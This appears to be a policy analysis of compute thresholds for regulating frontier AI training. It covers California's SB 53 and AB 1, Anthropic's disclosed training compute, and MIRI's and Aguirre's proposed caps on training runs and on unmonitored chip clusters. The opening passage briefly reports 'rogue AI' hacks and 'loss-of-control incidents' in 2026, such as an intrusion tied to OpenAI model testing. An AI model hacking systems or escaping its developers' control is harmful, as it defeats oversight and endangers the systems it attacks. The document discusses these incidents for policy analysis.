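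The intrusion is therefore a weak argument for lowering the line. If the line had been at 10^25, OpenAI still wouldn't have had to report it. To require a report, California would have needed a broader definition of an incident, which the state's own proposals include. *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that state officials wrote with outside experts, came out in November. Its recommendations, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a power to order emergency shutdowns.

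The political effect was larger than the legal one. In July, Wiener told KQED that the law was still strong. By September, he was calling the omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Without waiting for a new reporting rule, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for failing to secure and monitor its models during testing (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*).

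### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

McCandlish's main point was a better argument for a lower line. On 4 December 2026 he said that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced what AI could do, and that some took far fewer. He later clarified that the totals included training after the main run, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

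Few people outside Anthropic expected its training runs to grow so slowly. Claude models that led the field in 2026 used less than a quarter of the operations that Epoch AI estimates for Grok-3, released in February 2025. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used at most about three times as many operations as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month. If Anthropic had followed the industry's trend of fivefold growth a year, its ordinary releases would have passed 10^26 operations before the end of 2025.

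Anthropic wasn't short of money. At $140 million, a final training run of 10^26 operations would cost less than 2% of what the company spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. It evidently had better uses for the rest, such as experiments, serving customers and training more models. Developers under a cap could do the same things, which Anthropic seems to have found worthwhile even without a cap.

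McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI systems take over more of the research, even if training runs don't get much larger. He still considered compute an important input, but concluded that regulators should also look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, thinks Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, probably took more than 10^26 operations to train. If so, the line still covers the company's strongest models but not the ones just below them in strength. Anthropic would also still be a large frontier developer, which must publish a safety framework, because one model above the line is enough to qualify. But the law would not require it to publish a transparency report for a new model below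 the line, or to report an incident that involved only that model.

The disclosure also casts doubt on Kumar and Manning's forecast of 24 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2026. They assumed that training runs would keep growing, but one of the three or four leading developers mostly didn't make its runs larger. Other companies may have, and McCandlish said he had no access to their figures, so the forecast could still be roughly right.

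The implications are more serious for a cap. If a government had banned training above 10^26 operations at the start of 2026, most of that year's Claude models would have been legal, including several at the frontier. The ban might have stopped Mythos and Fable, but it wouldn't have kept Anthropic's models at their 2025 level. The forum user backslashN drew a similar lesson for treaties that rely on monitoring large clusters, and worried that clusters too small to monitor might soon be able to train dangerous models, if they can't already.

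### Anthropic's proposal and David Sacks's objection

When Anthropic backed SB 53 in 2025, it called 10^26 operations a starting point. In June 2026 it began recommending a threshold of 10^25 for large developers' models. McCandlish said the change would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. He also acknowledged that publishing the information put the company at a competitive disadvantage.

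David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the lower threshold on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models take around 10^27 operations, so a line at 10^25 is a hundred times too low and would cover developers of much weaker systems. He argued that small firms and independent developers would have to pay for safeguards meant for the largest companies, which can absorb the cost more easily.

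McCandlish's statement four days later undermined the first part. Some frontier models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so for them the gap is less than tenfold. Lowering the line from 10^26 to 10^25 would catch all of these models except those trained with the fewest operations.

The second part depends on what the law requires of a small firm. Anthropic's proposal is for large developers. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25 operations and kept the rest of SB 53, a firm with less than $500 million in revenue would have to publish transparency reports and report critical incidents. A company that can spend about $14 million on a final training run can also afford to prepare a report.

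Most independent developers wouldn't have even those duties. They usually adapt a model that someone else trained, and SB 53 covers only people who have used, or intend to use, enough computing to pass the line. Downloading a model trained with more than 10^25 operations and fine-tuning it for a few thousand dollars doesn't make anyone a frontier developer.

The developers who have reached 10^25 operations also don't look much like the ones Sacks is worried about. Of the 12 on Epoch's mid-2025 list, at least seven had revenue far above $500 million: Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, ByteDance, Huawei and Aramco. The others were start-ups, but they included Anthropic and xAI, which have since become very large.

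Sacks's objection will get stronger as cheaper compute lets university groups and small companies cross the line, most of them with models far behind the leaders'. Even a short report is a nuisance for a team of five, and the state would receive many reports about harmless models. The yearly review could address this by recommending an exemption for weak models, if the Legislature acted on it.

Sacks would also be right if Congress adopted a threshold of 10^25 operations and imposed a full set of duties on everyone above it, because the fixed costs would favour the largest companies. The tier for large developers makes the lower threshold tolerable.

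### AB 1

On 7 December 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would rewrite SB 53. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter article that goes through the bill, reports that it would lower the line to 10^25 operations. The bill would also treat AI systems that improve themselves as a catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz strongly supports it, assuming some technical problems are fixed.

AB 1 would widen the definition of a critical safety incident, the second condition that kept the Hugging Face intrusion out of SB 53. Bauer-Kahan's office says the new definition would include the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, or one hour if lives were at immediate risk.

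The bill also replaces the revenue test with a spending test. A large frontier developer would be one that spends more than $100 million a year on research and development for frontier AI. Spending is a better measure of who belongs in the upper tier, because it would include a start-up with billions in funding and no customers, and leave out a carmaker that trained one model as a side project. The state would assign evaluators to work inside the companies that meet the test.

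But it puts a dollar figure back into the law, which revives some of the problem with SB 1047. Ten years from now, $100 million would pay for about 20 final runs at 10^26 operations, so a developer could train several such models a year, pay its researchers and stay in the lower tier. SB 1047 would have exempted that developer entirely. The problem is smaller under AB 1 because the developer would still have the basic duties. The Legislature could reduce it further by counting any developer above some higher number of operations as large, whatever it spends.

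Sacks's complaint about small firms is stronger against AB 1 than against a lower line in SB 53, because AB 1 might add duties for developers in the lower tier. The bill would require developers to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them. In its summary, Bauer-Kahan's office doesn't limit that duty to large developers, although it says the strongest requirements apply only to them. Properly assessing how much a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons takes specialists, and a firm that has just spent $14 million on a final run may not have any.

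The Legislature's session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, within days of the Department of Technology's deadline for its first recommendations. Bonta is sponsoring both AB 1 and SB 27. SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that companies devote to AI research. Other states may follow California's decision. New York and Illinois already have similar laws on frontier AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, compares them with California's.

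If AB 1 takes effect in January 2028, a little over two years will have passed since Newsom signed SB 53. By then, if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, one operation will achieve about 12 times as much as it did at the signing. Cutting the line tenfold would roughly restore the level of ability it represented in 2025, and the Legislature would need to cut it by the same factor again about two years later to keep it there. Meanwhile, the cost of a run at the line would have fallen from about $140 million to about $10 million, partly because the line was lower and partly because chips were cheaper. That is workable in California because the law would mostly require developers who can afford $10 million to file reports. Under a cap, the same cut would make it illegal to train most of today's leading models again, and inspectors would have to monitor everyone with $10 million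 to spend.

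## Two proposed bans, above 10^24 and above 10^27 operations

Developers may train above the European and Californian thresholds, but two proposals would ban training above a set limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draft a treaty that bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants the ban to start at 10^27. No government has adopted either proposal.

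A training run of 10^24 operations already costs little more than $1 million, so regulators can't rely on price to deter people from breaking the lower ban and would have to track hardware from the day it takes effect. A run of 10^27 operations costs over $1 billion. If a dollar buys 40% more operations each year, the price of such a run will take about 20 years to fall to that of a 10^24 run today. But the higher cap would leave nearly all of today's models legal.

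### What MIRI's agreement would ban

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with current methods. In their draft, the United States and China lead a coalition of states and sit on an Executive Council. A technical body under the council runs the monitoring. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the same numbers.

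| Training run (FLOP) | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Declaration, approval and monitoring | 7.3 to 730 days |
| Above 10^23, on an existing model | Banned | 73 days |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | 730 days |

For a run in the monitored band, the developer would give the technical body its code, access to its data and an estimate of the total operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could test the model during training and order a pause. An earlier online draft, *Article IV*, was looser and treated 30 days without a response as approval.

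The limit of 10^23 operations covers post-training, which means further training of a finished model. The limit also applies to any training of a model that predates the agreement. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by mid-2025. Many of these are free to download, and nobody can take back the copies, so the draft lets people keep using them but restricts how much further they can train them.

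The agreement counts each operation on numbers of up to 16 bits as one operation and each operation on longer numbers as more than one, so a developer can't increase its allowance by changing the length of the numbers. The technical body could permit larger runs for specific purposes such as self-driving cars or medicine.

### Why MIRI chose such a low cap

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that nobody knows how many operations it takes to train a superintelligence. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when it is sensible to brake hard. MIRI thinks current models may be close to some dangerous abilities, such as doing AI research on their own, so it wants a cap well below the largest existing runs.

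The 10^24 limit also allows for delay, since MIRI imagines the agreement taking effect one or two years after the proposal. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 operations would then achieve what took 3 to 9 × 10^24 when the proposal was written. DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10^24, is within that range. The lower limit of 10^22 is meant to be high enough that hobbyists don't exceed it by accident, and Scher and colleagues say models of that size have so far seemed harmless.

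These are good reasons for a low cap, but they would also support 3 × 10^23 or 3 × 10^24 instead of 10^24. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. MIRI describes the choice as a gamble that 10^24 operations won't be enough for a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins.

The draft also relies on the assumption that the models already in use can't do much harm. Scher and colleagues say that if someone has trained a model that can largely automate AI research, governments will have to control how people run it as well as what they train. In August 2025, they judged that existing models weren't obviously capable of this. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish now expects AI systems to take over more of the research, so that judgement needs revisiting before anyone signs.

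MIRI admits that a low cap is also harder to enforce, because 1,000 chips doing a run of 10^24 operations are much less noticeable than 100,000 chips doing a run of 10^26. It gave this little weight when it chose its cap.

### Sixteen chips for two years

The agreement would require every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to sit in a declared, monitored facility. Smaller clusters could stay where they are. To see how this fits with the cap, let F be the cap in operations, S the peak speed of the largest cluster that needs no registration, and u the share of that speed it sustains. The time it needs to reach the cap is

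T = F / (u × S)

An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Sixteen of them at 50% utilisation perform 1.6 × 10^16 per second, so they take 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or 730 days, to reach 10^24 operations. Under the cost formula's more cautious assumptions of 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, they would need about five years.

The formula doesn't include price. An H100-equivalent is a unit of speed, so 16 of them will still need 730 days in 2040, whatever they cost and however few physical chips they take up. Seven B200s already equal about 16 H100-equivalents. Only a switch to even shorter numbers would reduce the time. If developers learn to train well with 4-bit arithmetic, chips with the same rating could do the run in about a year.

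As the price of compute falls, more buyers can afford the cluster. The table below applies the 40% yearly gain to both caps and to MIRI's registration line, starting from Scher and colleagues' 2025 figure of $500,000 for 16 H100s.

| Years from now | Run of 10^24 FLOP | Run of 10^27 FLOP | Cluster of 16 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.4 million | $1.4 billion | $500,000 |
| 5 | $260,000 | $260 million | $93,000 |
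| 10 | $48,000 | $48 million | $17,000 |
| 15 | $8,900 | $8.9 million | $3,200 |
| 20 | $1,700 | $1.7 million | $600 |

MIRI compares 16 H100s, priced at $500,000, to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. According to the Stanford study of export limits, computers were becoming uncontrollable at about the same price. MIRI's registration threshold therefore starts at about the price where export limits were beginning to fail, and that much computing power gets cheaper over time.

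MIRI says a two-year training run would be unprecedented and that someone might notice it. That's a fair point about companies, which would fall far behind their rivals during such a run. The two years give less protection against a patient group with no rivals to worry about, since every legal competitor must also stay below 10^24 operations.

### Is 16 chips too strict?

One critic of the draft calculated that 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to perform 5 × 10^26 operations, about the size of the largest known run in 2025. Since runs of that size hadn't caused a catastrophe, the critic argued, the agreement could safely allow more chips. If better algorithms made training ten times more efficient, a limit of 64 chips would mean that matching such a run still took about 50 years.

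MIRI replied that the two sides were using different caps. Its own draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a cap 500 times lower than the other side's. An unregistered cluster of 64 chips, running at MIRI's assumed speed, could reach 10^24 in about six months. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't settle where the cap should be. Someone who thinks 10^26 operations are harmless has no reason to accept a cap of 10^24, or to keep unregistered clusters that small.

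MIRI has been unsure where to set the threshold. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025), a talk from August 2025, put it at eight H100-equivalents, which cost $200,000 to $300,000. The November draft doubled it to 16 but says the technical body might have to return to eight. That would lengthen a run of 10^24 operations to four years, but a household with any given budget could also afford a registrable cluster about two years sooner.

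The main practical argument for the limit of 16 is that it affects few people now. Scher and colleagues say that individuals rarely own that much hardware, and that a few old games consoles wouldn't reach the limit. This was true in 2025, but the table suggests it won't stay true for long.

### Finding the clusters

Under the draft, states would have 120 days to find their clusters, move them into declared facilities where necessary, and send the technical body a list of the chips. They would update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

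The timeline in an appendix to the same document is less optimistic. Authorities are expected to be monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Clusters between 16 and 100 would take until the second year, which is about as long as a cluster of 16 needs to reach the cap.

Small clusters take longer to find because the easiest methods don't work on them. Satellites and electricity records can pick out a site with 10,000 H100s, whose chips alone draw 7 megawatts. Sixteen H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, so authorities would have to find them through sales records, mandatory reporting, compensation for owners who hand chips in, and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues expect that 100,000 chips in one place would be easy to find and that 10,000 would likely still be easy. They consider it unclear whether 1,000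 could be found easily, and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. MIRI says its own threshold of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

The 10^24 cap requires a low registration threshold. If the threshold were 1,000 H100-equivalents, an unregistered cluster could reach the cap in 12 days. But a low threshold puts most of the enforcement effort into the clusters that are hardest to find.

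The draft allows challenge inspections of suspicious sites. A state must let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and at first its only members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. This is plausible, since China refused to let American officials check exported computers in the 1990s. The draft partly compensates by having both countries keep using their own intelligence services and by offering whistleblowers asylum.

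States that break the rules, or never join, would face sanctions first. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb their data centres. A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its covered clusters before it left. These measures are aimed at governments and would be of little use against a few people with a small cluster in a country that obeys the agreement. There, the police would have to enforce the rules.

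### Changing the numbers

The technical body could propose new values for the cap and the registration line, and either member of the Executive Council could veto them. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the values at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The technical body would also test models trained in the monitored band, which would give it evidence of how capable models trained with a given number of operations have become.

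Scher and colleagues say that requiring consensus protects the rules from political pressure to relax them. The requirement also makes the existing limits just as hard to tighten. If compute prices fall and the two powers can't agree to lower the cap, it stays where it is while more and more people can afford to exceed it.

### Aguirre's cap at 10^27

Aguirre is a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. His plan would limit the training of any model to 10^27 operations and the speed of any AI system to 10^20 operations per second, which is the full rated speed of about 100,000 H100s. A system running at that speed would perform 10^27 operations in less than four months.

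Aguirre's speed cap also restricts long reasoning, which a training cap doesn't limit. The speed cap applies to a single connected system rather than to everything a company runs, so ordinary chatbots serving millions of separate users would stay far below it.

In March 2025 he could say that 10^27 operations was more than anyone had used to train a model, but that may no longer be true. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok-3, they passed 10^27 before the end of 2025. But most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than a tenth of the cap, so Anthropic could have trained them legally under his plan.

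Aguirre doesn't expect the cap alone to keep AI safe. He says that a limit on computation, unless it is quite low, probably won't prevent systems powerful enough to disrupt society. He intends the cap to stop a runaway to superintelligence. Below it, he would license models according to how capable, general and autonomous they are. A developer would need approval before training a model that was strong in all three respects, and would be liable for any harm it did, even if the developer was not at fault. MIRI's proposal doesn't also judge models by their abilities, so it relies more on its cap.

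### Counting the models behind a model

Aguirre also counts operations more broadly than the European Commission does. For any answer an AI gives, he would add up every computation that could have changed that answer, including training the model and preparing its data. If another AI wrote some of the data, he would also count that AI's training, and so on back, stopping only where a person significantly changed the material.

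Suppose a company trains a large model with 9 × 10^26 operations and uses its output to train a smaller one with 1.5 × 10^26. The Commission's rules leave out the larger model's training, so the smaller model would be far below 10^27. Aguirre adds the two and gets 1.05 × 10^27, which is over the cap. He likewise counts all of the original model's training toward the total for a fine-tuned version.

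Failed training runs don't count toward the limit if a person looked at the results and discarded the runs. If software chose the best of ten runs, the other nine presumably would count, since their results helped decide which model was kept.

Counting the operations used to train a model's parents fits the purpose of the cap better, because a distilled model inherits some of its parent's ability without repeating the parent's training. But it also means that breaking the rule can cost far less than a training run at the cap. Suppose a student spends about $14,000 to train a tiny model with 10^22 operations, using text from two large models that took 6 × 10^26 each. The student's model has a total of 1.2 × 10^27 and is illegal. Many of the people who broke the rule would have harmless models and not know they were over the cap.

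The operations behind AI-written training data are often impossible to count, because AI companies keep their training compute secret and the web is full of AI-written text. Aguirre proposes that every model output eventually carry a cryptographically signed record of the operations behind it. That could work for data that a developer buys or generates from now on, but it can't label the AI-written text already online, so regulators would need an exemption for small models or for old data.

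MIRI handles the same question through inspection. Its definition of a training run covers computation that adjusts a model's parameters, so it doesn't count the operations used to train any model that generated the data. Inspectors would examine the data and check that the method used to generate it is on the approved list. This takes more staff for each run but doesn't require knowing every model's training history.

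### Permission from the chip

Aguirre proposes that the United States first order a pause on training runs above 10^27 operations, on national security grounds. Within a year, developers would have to register runs above 10^25 operations, and chip companies would have to build controls into their hardware and software. An international agreement and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would follow.

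The controls would work much like the features that lock a stolen phone. A chip could block connections to chips not on an approved list, which would limit the size of clusters. It could run only a licensed number of operations and then stop until it gets a new licence. It could also send signed replies that show roughly where it is. A reply can't travel faster than light, so if it comes back within a few thousandths of a second, the chip must be within a certain distance.

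Any cluster capable of 10^18 operations per second would need regular permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips. Aguirre says this means about 1,000 H100s, or about 100 B200s costing $5 million. Those figures imply that a B200 is about ten times as fast as an H100, but it is only about 2.3 times as fast when both use numbers of the same length, so he must be counting operations on shorter numbers for the B200. A limit in operations per second has to specify the length of the numbers, as MIRI's H100-equivalent does.

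The formula for T gives a much longer time for Aguirre's limit of 10^27 operations than for MIRI's limit of 10^24. A cluster just under 10^18 operations per second, at 50% utilisation, would need over 60 years to reach 10^27. Aguirre could cut the maximum size of an uncontrolled cluster by a factor of ten as prices fell, which would lengthen that time. He could also raise it tenfold to spare small users and still have six years, whereas MIRI has no such slack.

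The two proposals differ on whether the hardware is ready. Aguirre says the relevant chips already have what a first version of his system needs. Scher and colleagues think a government that owns the chips could probably defeat their current security features. They expect good ones to take another two to five years to develop, and want inspectors on site in the meantime. They are right to be more cautious, because under an international ban the owner of the chips may be a state. But Aguirre's remote permission would cope much better with a growing number of clusters. If there were ten times as many, the extra permission requests would be handled automatically, while on-site inspection would need something like ten times as many inspectors.

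### How long a high price lasts

The final run alone would cost $1.4 billion at 10^27 operations, so only governments and very large companies can afford to go above that level. To finish in a year, they would also need about 80,000 H100s, which draw 56 megawatts before cooling. This makes Aguirre's cap fairly easy to monitor at first. He says checking compliance would take the cooperation of only a handful of large companies.

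If the price of compute falls by a factor of 1.4 a year, it takes 20.5 years to fall a thousandfold. It takes 17 years at Epoch AI's estimate of a 49% annual gain in performance per dollar, and 26 years at its older estimate of 30%. Aguirre's source has the cost of a given level of performance falling by about 30% a year, which is a 1.43-fold gain in performance per dollar and gives 19 years. Under the higher cap, enforcers therefore have about 17 to 26 years before the smallest forbidden run costs as little as the smallest run forbidden by MIRI's draft costs today.

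That range assumes a steady budget. A company whose training runs grow fivefold a year, as the leading developers' have, goes from 10^24 to 10^27 operations in a little over four years. In the first decade of a high cap, most of the additional developers to watch would probably be companies like this. They are easy to find because they have offices, staff and investors.

Aguirre accepts that his caps will become harder to maintain. As chips get faster, his controls will apply to ever smaller clusters and eventually to single chips. Better algorithms may also force the cap down, and with each tenfold cut, high prices provide nearly seven fewer years of protection. He still thinks the time gained is worthwhile.

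### Would controls on chips slow the fall in price?

MIRI's agreement would interfere with the fall in prices assumed so far. It restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips and into better ways of making them. It stops production at any factory that inspectors can't monitor, and it lets the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit is officially meant to keep a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement.

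If these rules held, the 40% yearly gain would shrink a lot, because most of it comes from new chip designs. The price of the H100 fell only about 7% a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, a tenfold fall would take more than 30 years instead of seven, and MIRI's 16-chip cluster would still cost about $240,000 after a decade. The H100's price might have fallen even less if better chips had not been replacing it. A limit on production would also push prices up, as the 2026 shortage did with rental prices.

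In the short run, however, chip rents might drop sharply just as the agreement came into force. The companies that now use huge numbers of chips for training would suddenly need fewer. They would run more inference instead, but probably not enough to use all the spare capacity at once.

Governments probably couldn't freeze chip technology for decades. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, while the relevant hardware companies employ around a million people. They suggest monitoring the companies instead of the people. The bigger difficulty is that factories use some of the same processes to make phone and AI chips. Banning those processes would also stop phones and laptops from improving. If the ban exempted them, manufacturing would keep improving for everything except AI chips, and ordinary processors would gradually catch up with the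 H100.

Aguirre expects the chip industry to stay enormous under his caps, so prices would keep falling much as they do now. His plan is not meant to slow hardware progress.

### When home computers start to count

Under MIRI's chip tracking, inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility, so in principle cheaper chips would be no easier to acquire secretly. Scher says roughly three factories make the main processors for nearly all AI chips, which makes tracking more realistic than it sounds.

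Tracking won't reach every chip, however. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought 100,000 to a million H100s into China. The draft also lets people keep small numbers of chips and calls only for "reasonable efforts" by states to monitor sales, on the expectation that few loose chips will remain once the larger clusters are registered. That expectation depends on the price of chips. If the number of owners follows the simple power law for budgets and compute per dollar grows 1.4 times a year, the number of people who can afford 16 H100-equivalents would rise over ten years about fivefold with α = 0.5 and 29-fold with α = 1. States would then have more sites to register and more sales to check.

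More efficient chips would also make each site harder to detect. If chips used a tenth of the energy, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw as much power as 1,000 H100s do now, the level at which Scher and colleagues stop being confident of finding a cluster. This is one reason they propose restricting research into efficient chips.

Hardware that isn't sold for AI could also cross the registration line. MIRI says an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the line of 16 H100s equals 48 to 160 home computers. If home computers also improve by 40% a year at a constant price, a single one will cross the line in about 12 to 15 years. The draft's definition of an AI chip already includes hardware that can be effectively repurposed for AI, but it leaves the details to an unwritten annex.

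The technical body would then have two unattractive choices. It could keep the registration threshold at 16 and register ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they say that doing so would be morally undesirable even if it worked. Or it could raise the threshold to 160, which would spare home users for about seven more years but cut the time an unregistered cluster needs to reach 10^24 operations from two years to 73 days.

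Aguirre's proposal would face the same problem later. A home computer with a third to a tenth of an H100's speed is 3,000 to 10,000 times slower than the clusters he would control, and would take 24 to 27 years to catch up at growth of 1.4 times a year. With remote controls built into most chips by then, his governor could in theory cover home computers too, but governments would still have to decide whether a private person needs permission to use one.

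## Proposals to lower the cap over time

A fixed cap allows more capable models every year, because developers keep learning to do more with the same number of operations. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an article for TIME, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a cap that falls over time. He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters and training runs, set a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, and "move it downward over the coming years" to make up for more efficient training algorithms. He didn't specify a starting number or a rate of reduction.

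His reason for lowering the cap is that algorithms improve, not that chips get cheaper, since cheaper chips don't change what a capped run produces. They do make a cap easier to break, and lowering the cap makes it easier still. The case for a falling cap therefore depends on how fast algorithms improve and how many people would obey it.

### A treaty with a yearly review

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) contains legal text for a cap that governments could lower. Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, worked on the draft with policy researcher Akash Wasil. The treaty would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 operations, the limit MIRI chose two years later. Developers using more than 10^21 operations, which cost about $1,400 today, would have to follow safeguards such as outside audits.

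Governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban, and an agency that they would still have to negotiate would adjust both numbers. In a summary, Miotti expects that both will need lowering as algorithms and other techniques improve, but the articles contain no rate, formula or voting rule. The agency could also lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely, so the cap is not strictly a one-way ratchet.

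The draft also bans possessing or using a system above the cap, so every cut would be retroactive. Suppose a company legally trains a model with 5 × 10^23 operations and the cap falls to about 3.3 × 10^23 the following year. The company would have to give the model up, and other governments would want proof that it had. Barnett calls verifiably deleting a model an unsolved problem, since ordinary training already leaves many copies on different chips. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by letting people keep using old models, but those models may be stronger than any that developers can legally train.

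Miotti's definition of a FLOP would also need fixing. It covers only operations on 32-bit numbers, while most modern training relies on numbers with fewer bits, so a literal reading could leave out much of the arithmetic the treaty is meant to limit.

### How fast the cap would have to move

Suppose a regulator multiplies the cap by a factor m each year, so that m below 1 lowers it and m above 1 raises it. As before, h is the yearly gain in operations per dollar and a is the yearly gain from better algorithms. For a run at the cap,

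effective compute changes by a factor of m × a each year

cost changes by a factor of m / h each year

The regulator has to set m = 1/a, dividing the cap by a every year, to keep the ability of a capped run constant. Keeping the run's cost constant instead requires raising the cap by setting m = h. The regulator can do both only if a × h = 1, which would require progress to stop.

Whatever m is, the effective compute that a dollar buys grows by a factor of a × h each year. With a = 3 and h = 1.4, that factor is 4.2. The regulator can only choose how much of this gain goes to raising the effective compute of legal runs and how much to lowering their cost. If the cap falls threefold a year, the effective compute of a run at the cap stays constant and its cost falls by a factor of 4.2 each year. If the cap rises by 40% a year, the cost stays constant and effective compute grows 4.2-fold. If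 the cap is fixed, effective compute triples each year and the cost falls by a factor of 1.4.

Other estimates of the two rates give a similar product. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses 1.5 for hardware and 3 for algorithms, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses 1.3 and 3.

The table starts from 10^24 operations and lowers the cap threefold a year.

| Years from now | Falling cap (FLOP) | Cost of a run at the falling cap | Today's H100s needed to finish it in a year | Cost if the cap stays at 10^24 |
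|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | $1.4 million | 80 | $1.4 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | $79,000 | 9 | $710,000 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | $4,500 | 1 | $360,000 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^21 | $250 | 0.1 | $180,000 |

The cap falls below 10^22 operations in a little over four years. A single H100 could then exceed it in less than ten months.

The falling cap would next reach gaming computers. MIRI estimates that most home hardware has a tenth to a third of the performance of an H100, so a home computer at 40% utilisation performs between 1.3 and 4.2 × 10^21 operations in a year. The cap would fall to that level in five or six years, or meet home computers in four or five years if they also improve by 40% a year.

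Lowering the cap also shortens the time an unregistered cluster needs to reach it. Under MIRI's assumptions, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100-equivalents needs two years to reach a cap of 10^24 operations. If the cap fell threefold a year, governments would have to lower the registration threshold at the same rate to preserve that delay, and the threshold would reach a single H100-equivalent in two and a half years. If they left the threshold at 16, after four years a cluster of that size could reach the cap in nine days.

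### What lowering the cap achieves

If everyone complies, lowering a cap can't make the permitted training runs more dangerous, because every run below the new cap was also legal under the old one. Large companies, which are easy to find, would probably comply. A government that wants to keep these companies from training models above a certain level of ability has to lower the cap as algorithms improve.

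Lowering the cap also seems to leave far more people able to break it. If the number of people who can afford a run follows the simple power law used earlier, the number who could break the cap grows by a factor of (a × h)^α a year. Over four years, that is an 18-fold increase with α = 0.5 and a 311-fold increase with α = 1, compared with twofold and 3.8-fold under a fixed cap.

But this comparison makes the fixed cap look better than it is. Suppose governments fear any model as capable as one trained with 10^24 operations today. In four years, training such a model will take only 1.2 × 10^22 operations, and under either cap the number of people who can afford it will have grown 18-fold or 311-fold. Under the fixed cap, these people can train the model legally, so they aren't potential lawbreakers. A lower cap gives the police a reason to stop them without making any of them more capable.

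If the cap kept falling, the police would have to enforce a law that someone could break with $4,500, or eventually with a gaming computer. Most of the people who broke it would probably be students and hobbyists training something harmless. Time spent inspecting these cases would leave less for the clusters that could train something much more dangerous. Barnett thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Lowering the cap can't prevent that, but it does keep the large clusters from training such a model first.

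A falling cap also keeps legal models at the same ability, while a secret developer with a fixed budget gains 4.2-fold a year. If the danger is a criminal using AI for cyberattacks, defenders may need better models, which a fixed cap would let them train. If the danger is a superintelligence that nobody can control, which is Yudkowsky's concern, better legal models add to the danger. People who disagree about lowering the cap may disagree because they differ on which of these dangers is worse.

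If the agreement collapsed after four years of a falling cap, a developer with the original $1.4 million could immediately do a training run 311 times larger than the last legal one. Under a fixed cap, the jump would be only 3.8-fold, because legal models would already have gained from four years of better algorithms. Lowering the cap prevents that gradual progress but allows a larger sudden jump if the agreement fails.

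### Measuring the gain from better algorithms

The usual figure of three times a year comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) summarises the study's finding that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year.

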